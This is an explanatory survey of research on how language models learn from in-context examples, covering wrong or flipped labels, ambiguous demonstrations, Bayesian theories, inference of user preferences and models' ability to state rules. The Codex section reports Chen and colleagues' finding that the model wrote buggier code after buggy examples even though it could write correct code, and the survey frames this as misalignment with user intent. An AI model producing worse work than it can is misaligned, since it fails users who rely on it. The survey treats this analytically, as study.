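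Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that prompts cannot make models of this size adopt flipped meanings. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, because more examples might have pushed the models further towards the flipped rule. In Krishna Kumar's tests, one flipped example lowered sentiment scores by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered them by more than 40. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples on two-label tasks, four times as many as Krishna Kumar.

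Other results vary with the task. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models were usually significantly worse at learning flipped labels than ordinary ones. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone worked very poorly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, and that training the model further on the examples worked much better. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all the models tested learned flipped labels on some tasks, including some models with little more than a billion weights.

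*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026) describes a related test that uses correct examples that go against a model's habits. Models answered questions about pictures that contradict what they had learned to expect. Adding up to 16 examples greatly raised the probability of the right answer on these pictures and hardly changed it on ordinary ones. The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons in writing before it answers did no better than the version that doesn't.

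### Recognising a task or learning a new mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that models do two things with demonstrations. *Task recognition* is much the same as task location, picking out a task that the model already knows. *Task learning* means picking up a new relation between inputs and labels from the pairs. If a model only recognises tasks, its answer depends on which inputs and labels appear but not on how they are paired:

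P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Shuffling the labels among the examples would then change nothing. Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition alone. To measure learning, they removed all wording about the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these for each prompt because even "0" had a negative association for the models.

Across 16 data sets and three families of base models, accuracy with random labels stayed nearly flat as models grew and were given more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about ten points after eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels started low and rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with correct ordinary labels. Min and colleagues mostly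 tested models with 13 billion weights or fewer, and Pan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between correct and random labels widens in larger models.

Even this doesn't show a model learning a task from nothing, because a prompt that labels good reviews "1" and bad ones "0" gives the model a new code for a distinction it already knows. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the examples to a familiar concept and then attaches the new labels to it. Their finding that accuracy with abstract labels rose much more slowly on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment fits this explanation.

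More recent tests confirm that the set of labels strongly guides the answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label result on six base models with up to 8 billion weights, then gave all eight demonstrations the same label. In one task, the model decided whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fitted a dog or a cat. Qwen3-8B was right on 86% of the dog descriptions when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", and none when all eight were.

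The rule "always answer cat" fits eight such examples, so the collapse is not simply a mistake. Liu's test with varied nonsense words is harder to explain this way. With labels drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models treated the words in the label position as the permitted answers, much as Min and colleagues would have predicted. Instruction-tuned models behaved similarly when given the text as a plain document. Formatting it as a chat reduced the loss to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though the effect varied between model families.

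### Bugs in the user's code

Wrong labels in a test are artificial, but people often give models work that contains mistakes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, a version of GPT trained further on public code. They wrote solutions with subtle bugs to 30 programming problems, of the kind in this invented function:

```
def sum_to(n):
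    """Add up the whole numbers from 1 to n."""
    return sum(range(1, n))
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so a function that uses it to loop from 1 to n leaves out the last number. The code runs without an error and looks reasonable at a glance. Chen and colleagues gave Codex three solved problems before a new one, with either correct or buggy solutions. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

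Chen and colleagues called this a failure of alignment. By their definition, a model is misaligned with a user's intent if it doesn't produce the output the user would prefer, even though it can produce that output and can tell that the user wants it. Codex met the first condition, because it wrote better code after correct examples. For the second, they assumed that a little further training would teach Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code. That is plausible, but being able to learn to use the instruction doesn't show that Codex understood it during the test.

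They also considered whether Codex performed worse only because the bugs made the prompt unlike its training data. They thought this probably explained little, since public code contains many similar bugs.

### Missing the intent or predicting the document

Codex might have written bugs because it failed to infer that the user wanted working code, or because it correctly predicted what would come next in the file. A file with three carelessly written functions probably has a careless author, whose next function is more likely than usual to contain a bug. Codex had learned to predict code, so a buggy continuation can be the right prediction. Chen and colleagues favoured the second explanation and said Codex was better understood as "trying" to continue the prompt than as trying to help.

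The comment's limited effect supports the view that the model was predicting the rest of the file. The comment asked for correct code despite the earlier bugs, which left little doubt about what the user wanted, so a model that had only missed the intent should have improved a good deal. A model that predicts files treats the comment as one more line of the file, and a programmer who mentions bugs doesn't necessarily stop writing them.

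The effect of model size is weaker evidence. A larger model should be better at inferring what a user wants, but the gap grew with size, which suggests that larger models were also better at inferring what sort of author wrote the file. However, larger models write more correct code to begin with, so their accuracy has further to fall.

In other cases the model appears to miss the problem. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on half-written functions containing something that would become a bug if the model finished them in the usual way. On one set of problems, the share of working programs fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. The models did better, at 4–9%, when they had no half-written code. In 90% of the cases examined, they wrote the same ending as they had for the clean version. They carried on as if the code were sound, so they were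 not imitating a careless author.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a model overlooks a bug, it needs to get better at reading code, but a model that continues bad code with more bad code may already read it well and need training that rewards it for doing what the user wants. OpenAI's researchers suggested training on human ratings for this purpose, which OpenAI did with InstructGPT the following year.

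### Inside a model that copies wrong labels

If a model copies a mistake that it could have avoided, its hidden state may contain some trace of the right answer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt looked for such traces in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models demonstrations whose labels were all wrong in a consistent way, for example by giving each class the name of the next. With 40 such demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct ones. Random labels lowered it by 15 points.

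A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, each of which adjusts the hidden state before passing it on. Normally only the last layer's result becomes a prediction. Halawi and colleagues used a method called the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to the hidden state h after an earlier layer ℓ:

prediction after layer ℓ = softmax(W · LayerNorm(hₗ))

LayerNorm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for each possible token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These are roughly the probabilities the model would have output if it had stopped there.

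| GPT-J, average accuracy on 14 data sets (%) | Correct labels | Consistently wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 65.5 | 37.4 |
| Stopped after layer 16 | 64.0 | 47.7 |

When the demonstrations had wrong labels, stopping the model before its final layer raised accuracy by ten points. In most data sets, the predictions after correct and wrong demonstrations were similar up to about layer 13 and then diverged. Halawi and colleagues saw the same pattern in ten other models, three of them instruction-tuned.

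They traced part of the copying to *attention heads*, components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the prompt. In a small artificial task, the prompt labelled vegetables such as tomato and kale as "sport". When the model reached "beet", certain heads in the later layers took the label "sport" from the earlier vegetables and made it a more likely answer. Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the model's heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, averaged over the 14 data sets. Accuracy with correct demonstrations barely changed, and switching off five random heads had little effect.

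Halawi and colleagues had conjectured that the model computes the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. The figures only partly support this. Even when stopped early, GPT-J was 16 points less accurate after wrong demonstrations than after correct ones, so the earlier layers did not hold the right answer in every case. Liu found a clearer example in Llama-3.2-1B when all the demonstrations had the same label. The logit lens gave the right answer almost every time in the middle layers, but by layer 14 it never did.

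Finding the right answer in a model's hidden state also doesn't show that the model has inferred that the user wants it. The hidden state may encode that a review is favourable even though the model has identified its task as labelling reviews the way the prompt does. The later layers would then be carrying out that task rather than suppressing what the user wants, and any mistake would be in the choice of task.

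### One wrong example among several

In the tests so far, most or all of the labels were unreliable. A user is more likely to make one mistake in an otherwise correct list, and then the other examples show what was meant. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested this in March 2026 with small sums in which a question mark replaces the operator:

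```
4 ? 5 = 9
7 ? 3 = 4
2 ? 6 = 8
8 ? 1 = 9
9 ? 4 =
```

Three of the four examples are additions and one is a subtraction. The prompt says the question mark stands for a single operator, so most people would treat the second line as a slip and answer 13. Unlike the sentiment of a review, the meaning of the question mark can only come from the examples. Without examples, Qwen3-4B was right 37% of the time, about the same as guessing among three operators. With four correct examples, it was right 99% of the time.

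Jiao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, which reasoned in writing before answering, and two instruction-tuned Llama models. They used this task and another in which invented words stand for colours and objects. One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when the other seven of eight examples were correct, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position in the list.

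When the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, Qwen3-4B used the operator from that example 81% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B did so 71% of the time. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would have given about 50%.

Jiao and colleagues then trained small classifiers to detect each operator in the hidden state. After a prompt with one wrong example, the classifiers found signs of both the majority's operator and the wrong example's, mostly in the early and middle layers. The model's predictions clearly favored one operator only in the late layers. The models therefore probably represented both operators and sometimes used the wrong one, rather than missing the majority's.

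As in GPT-J, switching off selected attention heads helped, but not by much. The largest relative improvement was about 11%, in Llama-3.2-3B, and the gain for Qwen3-4B never exceeded 2%. All four models are small, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, so the size of the losses in much larger commercial models could be quite different. A single bad example could still hurt the Qwen3 models' performance even when they wrote out their reasoning.

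## Examples that fit more than one task

If a prompt contains three additions and one subtraction, the majority shows which operation the user meant. But a prompt's examples can all be correct and still fit two tasks. If each example pairs a country with a city that is both its capital and its largest city, the task could be to name either one. Tamkin and colleagues built a set of tests called AmbiBench to see how models and people handle such examples.

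### Two features in every sentence

Each AmbiBench sentence has two features, and either could decide its label. "The duck is in the marsh" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. Other sentences combine a religious or secular leader with "he" or "she", or a proper or common noun with a verb that may be negated. With two features in each of three kinds of sentence, there are six tasks. Here is a prompt in the AmbiBench format:

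```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a [category withheld] and 'Y' otherwise.
The duck is in the marsh.
>X
The reporter is in the theatre.
>Y
The student is in the canyon.
>
```

The missing category could be an animal or an outdoor place, since both fit the first two sentences. The third sentence puts a person outdoors, so the answer is Y if the rule is about animals and X if it is about places. Nothing in the prompt favours either rule, so anyone answering can only guess. If the instruction names the category, the answer is certain.

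In the first experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts of this kind with the category named and 720 with it withheld. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes, with and without training on human feedback, and two models from other developers. They also paid people online to answer one such prompt each, so that nobody could learn from earlier prompts.

When the instruction withheld the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected. Some base models scored lower because they wrote letters other than X and Y. But when the category was negation, people were right every time. People seem to find a "not" the obvious thing to label, which helps only if the person who set the task does too.

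When the instruction named the category, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Two large models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did fairly badly, including davinci (the largest GPT-3 base model) and the smaller models trained on feedback, so neither size nor feedback training was enough on its own.

### Finding the rule from twenty examples

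In the second experiment, models and 96 people saw up to 20 labelled sentences but were never told the category. They predicted each label before seeing the correct one. The two features varied independently, so the examples gradually showed which feature determined the label.

After the first labelled sentence, two rules remain possible, and each further sentence has an even chance of ruling one out. An ideal learner would therefore know the rule after five sentences in 15 cases out of 16. Tamkin and colleagues used such a learner for comparison. It guesses until only one rule remains and is always right afterwards.

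Both the people and every model fell well short of the ideal. The best model, text-davinci-002, was significantly more accurate than the people. The people did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which has 178 billion weights, and the much smaller base model curie. Feedback training greatly improved the largest GPT-3 model but made the curie-sized one worse. By the end, the small models always answered X or Y, so they had learned the format.

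Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman performance. They tested a single sample of people, who may have tired or lost interest over 20 sentences, so the human score probably reflects patience as well as ability.

In a more practical test, an employee wants a model to write commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service, and supplies two examples. Both are for users with Japanese names, and both put the storage in Japan. The next user is named Margaret Richards. The employee may want all the storage in Japan, or may want the location to depend on the user.

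The model text-davinci-002 chose a location outside Japan far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example in which a name of a given origin did not change the location made the model's answers for names of that origin almost perfect. A user might never notice a wrong location, since it is a single setting in a long command.

### Practice with ambiguity

It is a little surprising that feedback training helped, because OpenAI described it as training to follow instructions, not to work out a rule from examples. However, some prompts in InstructGPT's training data combined an instruction with a few examples. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of these were ambiguous and had taught the models to look for the intended task.

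To test this, they trained the base model davinci further on 272 AmbiBench prompts from four of the six tasks, then tested it on the other two. They did this three times, holding out a different pair each time. This completely closed the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002, and davinci appeared to do better over the first eight examples.

A control group of models was trained on similar but unambiguous prompts, in which one of the two features never changed. For example, a prompt might mention both animals and people but place all of them indoors, so only the subject could explain the labels. The control models did not improve at all.

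The control shows that davinci needed more than practice with the format. The ambiguous prompts also gave it practice in identifying which of two changing features matched the label. The result supports the suspicion about OpenAI's training data but can't confirm it, because OpenAI did not release the data. The held-out tasks had the same layout and only two candidate rules, so the improvement might not carry over to real requests, which can have many readings.

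### Weighing one task against another

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that an ideal learner would assign to each task:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example₁ | task) × … × P(exampleₙ | task)

P(task), often called the *prior*, is how likely the task was before the learner saw any examples. Each further term is the probability of that example if the task were the intended one. ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for every task and then scales the results to add up to 1.

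Suppose the animal rule and the outdoor rule are equally likely at first, and 10% of labels are wrong. The example "The student is in the canyon", labelled X, fits the outdoor rule but not the animal rule. The label has a probability of 0.9 under the outdoor rule and 0.1 under the animal rule, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the outdoor rule. A second example that fits only the outdoor rule multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, which makes the outdoor rule about 99% likely.

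An example that fits both rules multiplies both sides by 0.9 and leaves the odds where they were.

The prior can matter a great deal. The last column of this table shows what happens if the learner starts out thinking the other task is 99 times as likely.

| Telling examples | Probability of the intended task, equal priors | Probability if the other task starts 99 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
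| 1 | 90% | 8% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 88% |

A wrong label cancels out only one correct label. With two candidate tasks and equal priors, seven correct examples and one wrong one still leave odds of more than 500,000 to 1 in favor of the correct task. The small models that still made mistakes when one of eight example sums was wrong were evidently not weighing the evidence this way.

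An ideal learner can also average the answers each task would give, weighted by the task's probability, instead of committing to one task. After one example that separates the two rules, it would give the outdoor rule's answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% on the next such example.

### How next-word prediction could produce this

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, showed how a language model could come to follow Bayes' rule by learning to predict text, without being programmed to do so.

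They imagine that each training document has a hidden *concept*, which influences every word in it. In a short biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow the name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. The correct prediction is an average over all the concepts:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | concept, text) × P(concept | text)

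This is the same averaging as before, with concepts in place of tasks. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the biography concept fits well and makes "Polish" the likely next word.

The difficulty is that a prompt of this kind doesn't look like a biography. Real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is improbable and could mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues therefore compared the intended concept θ* with each rival θ over a prompt of n examples:

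r = (1/n) × log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

Ignoring the priors, the rival's weight relative to the intended concept is e^(n × r). If r settles at a negative value, that weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. An r of about −2.2 corresponds to the ninefold change per example in the table above.

They proved that r is negative in the long run if the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the joins. The joins add a limited error per example, while every word inside an example, including the input, can add evidence, so longer examples help. In a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab, researchers used this to explain why random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' tests. Random labels remove one source of evidence and add some noise, but the rest of the prompt still gives evidence of the task.

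The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The training text comes from a mixture of *hidden Markov models*, simple text generators that step between hidden states with fixed probabilities and write a word at each step.
- The language model has learned the probabilities of that text exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training text.
- The mark that separates examples, such as a new line, isn't much more likely under one concept than another.

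Xie and colleagues then tested the idea on small models, using artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. When all the training text came from one concept, extra examples made no difference. Examples also didn't help when the words in the text followed one another at random, or when the prompt used a concept that was not in the training text.

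The theory did not cover some of the results. With 64 examples, a 12-layer model was right 81% of the time and a 16-layer model 85%, although the two predicted ordinary text equally well. In some settings, models did better with no examples than with a few, much as one example had lowered GPT-3's score on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt is distracting at first.

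### Are real models Bayesian?

Xie and colleagues showed that next-word prediction can lead to Bayesian inference under certain conditions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that their proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Real text is much messier than the output of five small generators, and no model fits it exactly.

The theory also has trouble explaining new tasks, because it assumes a model can only pick out concepts it met in training. The Stanford AI Lab post mentions a test in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The post suggests that a concept may have several parts, such as a subject and an operation like swapping labels, which a model can combine in new ways. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers another possible answer. Small models trained on a mixture of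 tasks behaved either like a Bayesian learner that considers only the training tasks or like one that considers the whole range from which those tasks came. Which one they resembled depended on how varied the tasks were and how long training lasted.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raise the most direct objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested whether language models satisfy the *martingale property*. Suppose a learner gives a coin a 70% chance of landing heads. If it invents the next toss from its own forecast and adds the result to the record, the forecast may rise or fall, but it should still average 70% over many invented tosses, because those tosses contain no new information. Language models violated this property. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would, and Falck and colleagues concluded that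 in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The martingale test applies to data whose order doesn't matter. In Xie and colleagues' theory, order can matter because of the transitions between examples, and in their tests, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Falck and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against an ideal learner that ignores order than against Xie and colleagues' theory.

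Later work has measured the departures from Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable base models update their probabilities more consistently with the rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested whether models' beliefs were consistent with each other and whether they matched a known correct answer, and found that models generally still violate the rule. Both findings can be true, since a model can get closer to the rule without following it.

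To identify the task a user meant, a model may only need to rank the right task as most likely, even if the probability it assigns is wrong. Bayes' rule is then useful mainly for showing that the ranking should depend on how strongly the examples favour each task and how likely each task was before the examples were given.

### What models expect before they see the examples

In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier Bayesian proofs for assuming that a model has learned its training text almost perfectly. They also reject one proof's conclusion that examples always make a prompt less ambiguous, which often contradicts experiments. They attribute this mistake to leaving out the prior, which makes some tasks more likely than others before the model sees any examples. Their own proof includes the prior and gives a threshold for when examples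 work.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which feature models rely on when the examples fit more than one, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one test, they gave models 16 demonstrations in which good film reviews were labelled "1" and bad restaurant reviews "0", so the label could stand for either the opinion or the subject. They then had the models label reviews that separate the two, such as a good review of a restaurant.

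| Features that fit the demonstrations equally well | davinci: % following the first | text-davinci-002: % following the first |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, or the final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment, or film versus restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, or the genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| The answer to a yes-or-no question, or the question word | 39.8 | 79.7 |
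| Whether a comment is toxic, or the gender it mentions | 47.9 | 45.9 |

Both models nearly always used sentiment rather than punctuation, as most people probably would. On pairs of sentences, the base model davinci often used a shallow feature such as genre, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the feature the data set's makers intended. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. If so, text-davinci-002 was better at predicting what makers of data sets usually want, which may differ from what a particular user wants.

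They also tried to steer the models towards the less favoured feature. They replaced half the demonstrations with ones that fit only that feature, used descriptive labels such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, or wrote an explanation after each example.

| text-davinci-002, % following the intended feature instead of sentiment | Film or restaurant | Length | Final punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
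| No help | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Eight telling examples | 99.3 | 23.9 | 2.0 |
| Descriptive labels | 99.5 | 72.3 | 3.4 |
| Instruction | 98.9 | 18.9 | about 15 |
| Explanations | 73.6 | 57.4 | 49.5 |

Eight examples that fit only the intended task were enough to switch the model from sentiment to the subject of the review, but eight hardly affected its answers when the intended feature was punctuation. For an ideal learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong, eight such examples would change the odds between the two tasks by a factor of 43 million. Either the model assigned a punctuation rule an extremely low prior probability, or it had trouble detecting how a review ended. Si and colleagues suspect that some features, such as the words two sentences share, are hard for models to recognise. A model could then identify the rule and still be unable to apply it.

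Instructions helped text-davinci-002 considerably on average but did not help davinci. Descriptive labels sometimes worked better than examples that made the intended rule clear, as they did for length. Users who wanted these models to follow an unusual rule would have done well to name it in the labels as well as show it in the examples.

### From demonstrations to an unstated preference

Newer models can use what a person does to fill in what an instruction leaves out. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person tells a robot to "stay away" without saying from what, and demonstrates the movement. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from a table, the model can infer that the person meant "stay away from the table". The researchers used the completed instructions to train the robot.

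*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find a preference and then act on it. A simulated household robot gets a vague instruction and three records of what the user did before with different objects in different rooms. In one case, the user puts oranges, apples and a strawberry on the bed, but a DVD and a pen on a table. The new room contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. The older model GPT-4.1 put the two fruits on the bed and left the pencil alone, while Llama3-8B also put the pencil on the bed.

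The benchmark has 290 preferences, and the main tests cover where the user puts things and the order in which the user does chores. Xu and colleagues first had each model choose the relevant preference from a list, which is easier than describing it unaided. They then counted how many actions they had to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 actions for placement and 36 for order. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received written records of the user's actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video frames.

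| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement: preference chosen correctly (%) | 92.5 | 89.9 | 63.3 |
| Placement: same, without demonstrations (%) | 82.0 | 82.5 | 31.9 |
| Placement: corrections, planning straight from demonstrations | 6.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Placement: corrections, after choosing a preference | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Placement: corrections, when told the right preference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
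| Order: preference chosen correctly (%) | 78.0 | 76.9 | 52.1 |
| Order: same, without demonstrations (%) | 18.7 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Order: corrections, planning straight from demonstrations | 21.9 | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| Order: corrections, after choosing a preference | 12.5 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Order: corrections, when told the right preference | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.2 |

GPT-5.5 therefore misidentified the preference about 8% of the time for placement and 22% for order. Gemini did so 37% and 48% of the time, though it also had to work out from the video what the user was doing. The results for order are better evidence that models learn from the demonstrations, because without them GPT-5.5 chose only 18.7% of the order preferences correctly, compared with 82% of the placement preferences. It could presumably infer most of the placement preferences from the room, the instruction and common sense.

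Xu and colleagues conclude that the models fail mostly at finding the preference and less at planning. The placement results support this, since all three models made almost no mistakes once they knew the preference. The order results support it less, because GPT-5.5's plans still needed 9.8 corrections when it was told the right preference, compared with 12.5 when it had to choose the preference itself. Most of its error on order therefore came from acting on the preference.

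The models almost always did what the instruction literally asked, and the language models that read written records did so more than 95% of the time. But they often missed what the user had shown without saying. After watching someone wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini often went straight to the cutting. It was much more likely to turn on the tap if it had first written down that the user goes to the sink before using the knife.

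The instructions for planning straight from the demonstrations did not mention preferences. Xu and colleagues also tested telling Gemini to work out the user's preference silently before planning. Averaged over placement and order, this lowered the number of corrections from 16.6 to 10.1, and writing the preference down lowered it to 8.2. Much of Gemini's error had come from planning without first trying to infer a preference.

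## Stating a rule and applying it

Gemini made better plans for the household robot when it first wrote down what the user seemed to prefer. This helps only if a model can describe the preference correctly and then follow its own description. Researchers have found models that do a task well but describe it wrongly, and models that describe a task correctly but do it badly.

### Asking for the instruction

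*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could work out an instruction from five input-output pairs, such as "early" with "late" and "heavy" with "light". The prompt described a friend who had received an instruction and five inputs, and had written an output for each. It ended with "The instruction was", which the model had to complete. For the pairs above, a good ending would be "to write the opposite of each word". The 24 tasks ranged from picking out a word's first letter to translating words and rating how similar two sentences are.

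Honovich and colleagues scored the instructions in two ways. The first, BERTScore, uses a language model to measure how close an instruction is in meaning to ones that people wrote for the same task. The second, *execution accuracy*, measures whether following the instruction works. They gave the instruction to the largest InstructGPT model, without the examples, and had it process 100 new inputs for each task:

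execution accuracy = average of score(M(I, x), y) over the new inputs

Here, I is the instruction, x is an input, y is the right output, and M(I, x) is what InstructGPT writes when given I and x.

| Who wrote the instruction | Likeness to human instructions (BERTScore) | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| InstructGPT | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| People | 60.0 | 66.4 |

GPT-3 often wrote no instruction, only a phrase such as "The friend's output was:". None of the smaller models reached 9% execution accuracy, with or without InstructGPT's training. The instructions people wrote scored 66.4%, which understates how well they did. When the researchers checked these instructions by hand, about 92% were correct on average, but InstructGPT could not carry out every task even with a correct instruction, which lowered the score.

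InstructGPT could state the rule for the first-letter task, where its most common answer was "Write the first letter of each word." It failed to state the rule for opposites, although it could supply the right opposite 83% of the time after five examples and so had usually identified the task. Of its instructions for opposites, 60% were "Reverse the input" and another 11% were "Reverse the word". A person might take this to mean reversing the meaning, but InstructGPT reversed the letters when it followed the instruction, which would turn "early" into "ylrae".

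The result was similar for the passive voice. InstructGPT converted every test sentence correctly after five examples, but 98% of the instructions it wrote were only to swap the subject and the object. Following that instruction turns "The cook thanked the waiter" into "The waiter thanked the cook".

The instruction InstructGPT most often wrote for rating the similarity of two sentences described the task accurately, including the scale from 0 to 5. But when it did the task itself after seeing five examples, it gave the right rating only 15% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among the six ratings.

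### Wrong instructions that work

Execution accuracy also depends on the model that follows the instruction. For plurals, InstructGPT's instruction was often to add an "s" to each word. This is wrong for many nouns, but the model following it often wrote the correct plural anyway, in one case turning "life" into "lives". GPT-3 outscored InstructGPT on the passive voice task because its text, "The friend wrote the following output:", happened to prompt InstructGPT to rephrase many sentences in the passive.

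Newer models also differ in how literally they follow written rules. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) tested models on published grading schemes that have no grade for certain cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled most of these gaps without saying so, far more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 did. An incomplete instruction might therefore score higher with Haiku than with the other two.

In AmbiBench, text-davinci-002 learned to label sentences better than people did. In a small follow-up, Tamkin and colleagues showed the model 20 labelled sentences, asked it what the withheld category was, and checked its descriptions by hand. It sometimes correctly identified the categories of religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four. The newer text-davinci-003 often replied that it needed more context, so they asked for its best guess, but it struggled too.

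Some of the wrong answers named another category, such as animals when the rule was about outdoor places. Others were true statements repeated from the prompt, such as "The category is withheld". The models may have known more about the rule than these answers showed. The result is also tentative because there were only 10 or 20 answers per category.

### Correct definitions, wrong uses

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite problem, in which models can explain a concept but not use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time.

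Among people, a good definition usually goes with an ability to use the concept. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus for the same reason. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if only a person who understands the concept could answer them all correctly. In symbols, let f be any way a person might interpret the concept, f* the correct way, and S the keystone:

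if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind them. In the main tests the keystone was a single question, the definition, and the *potemkin rate* was the share of later answers that were wrong:

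potemkin rate = P(wrong use of the concept | correct definition)

For yes-or-no questions, they doubled this figure so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

| What the model had to do | Published potemkin rate | Answers wrong (%) | Best and worst model (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 28 | 24 and 33 |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40 | 23 and 62 |
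| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40 | 29 and 52 |

One of their examples concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Here is an invented verse with its last word missing:

```
The evening train was running late,
The platform lamps were burning low,
A porter leaned against the gate
And watched the tracks fill up with ____
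```

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but used words that did not rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that the words did not rhyme, so ignorance of how they sound probably did not cause the mistake.

To measure how common such contradictions are, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate prompt whether each one was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. A consistent model can still apply concepts incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but got 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

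### Objections to the potemkin rate

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that doubling the error rate makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. This is a fair complaint about classification, where a rate of 0.55 means about 28% of answers were wrong. But the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled. The models got about 40% of those tasks wrong.

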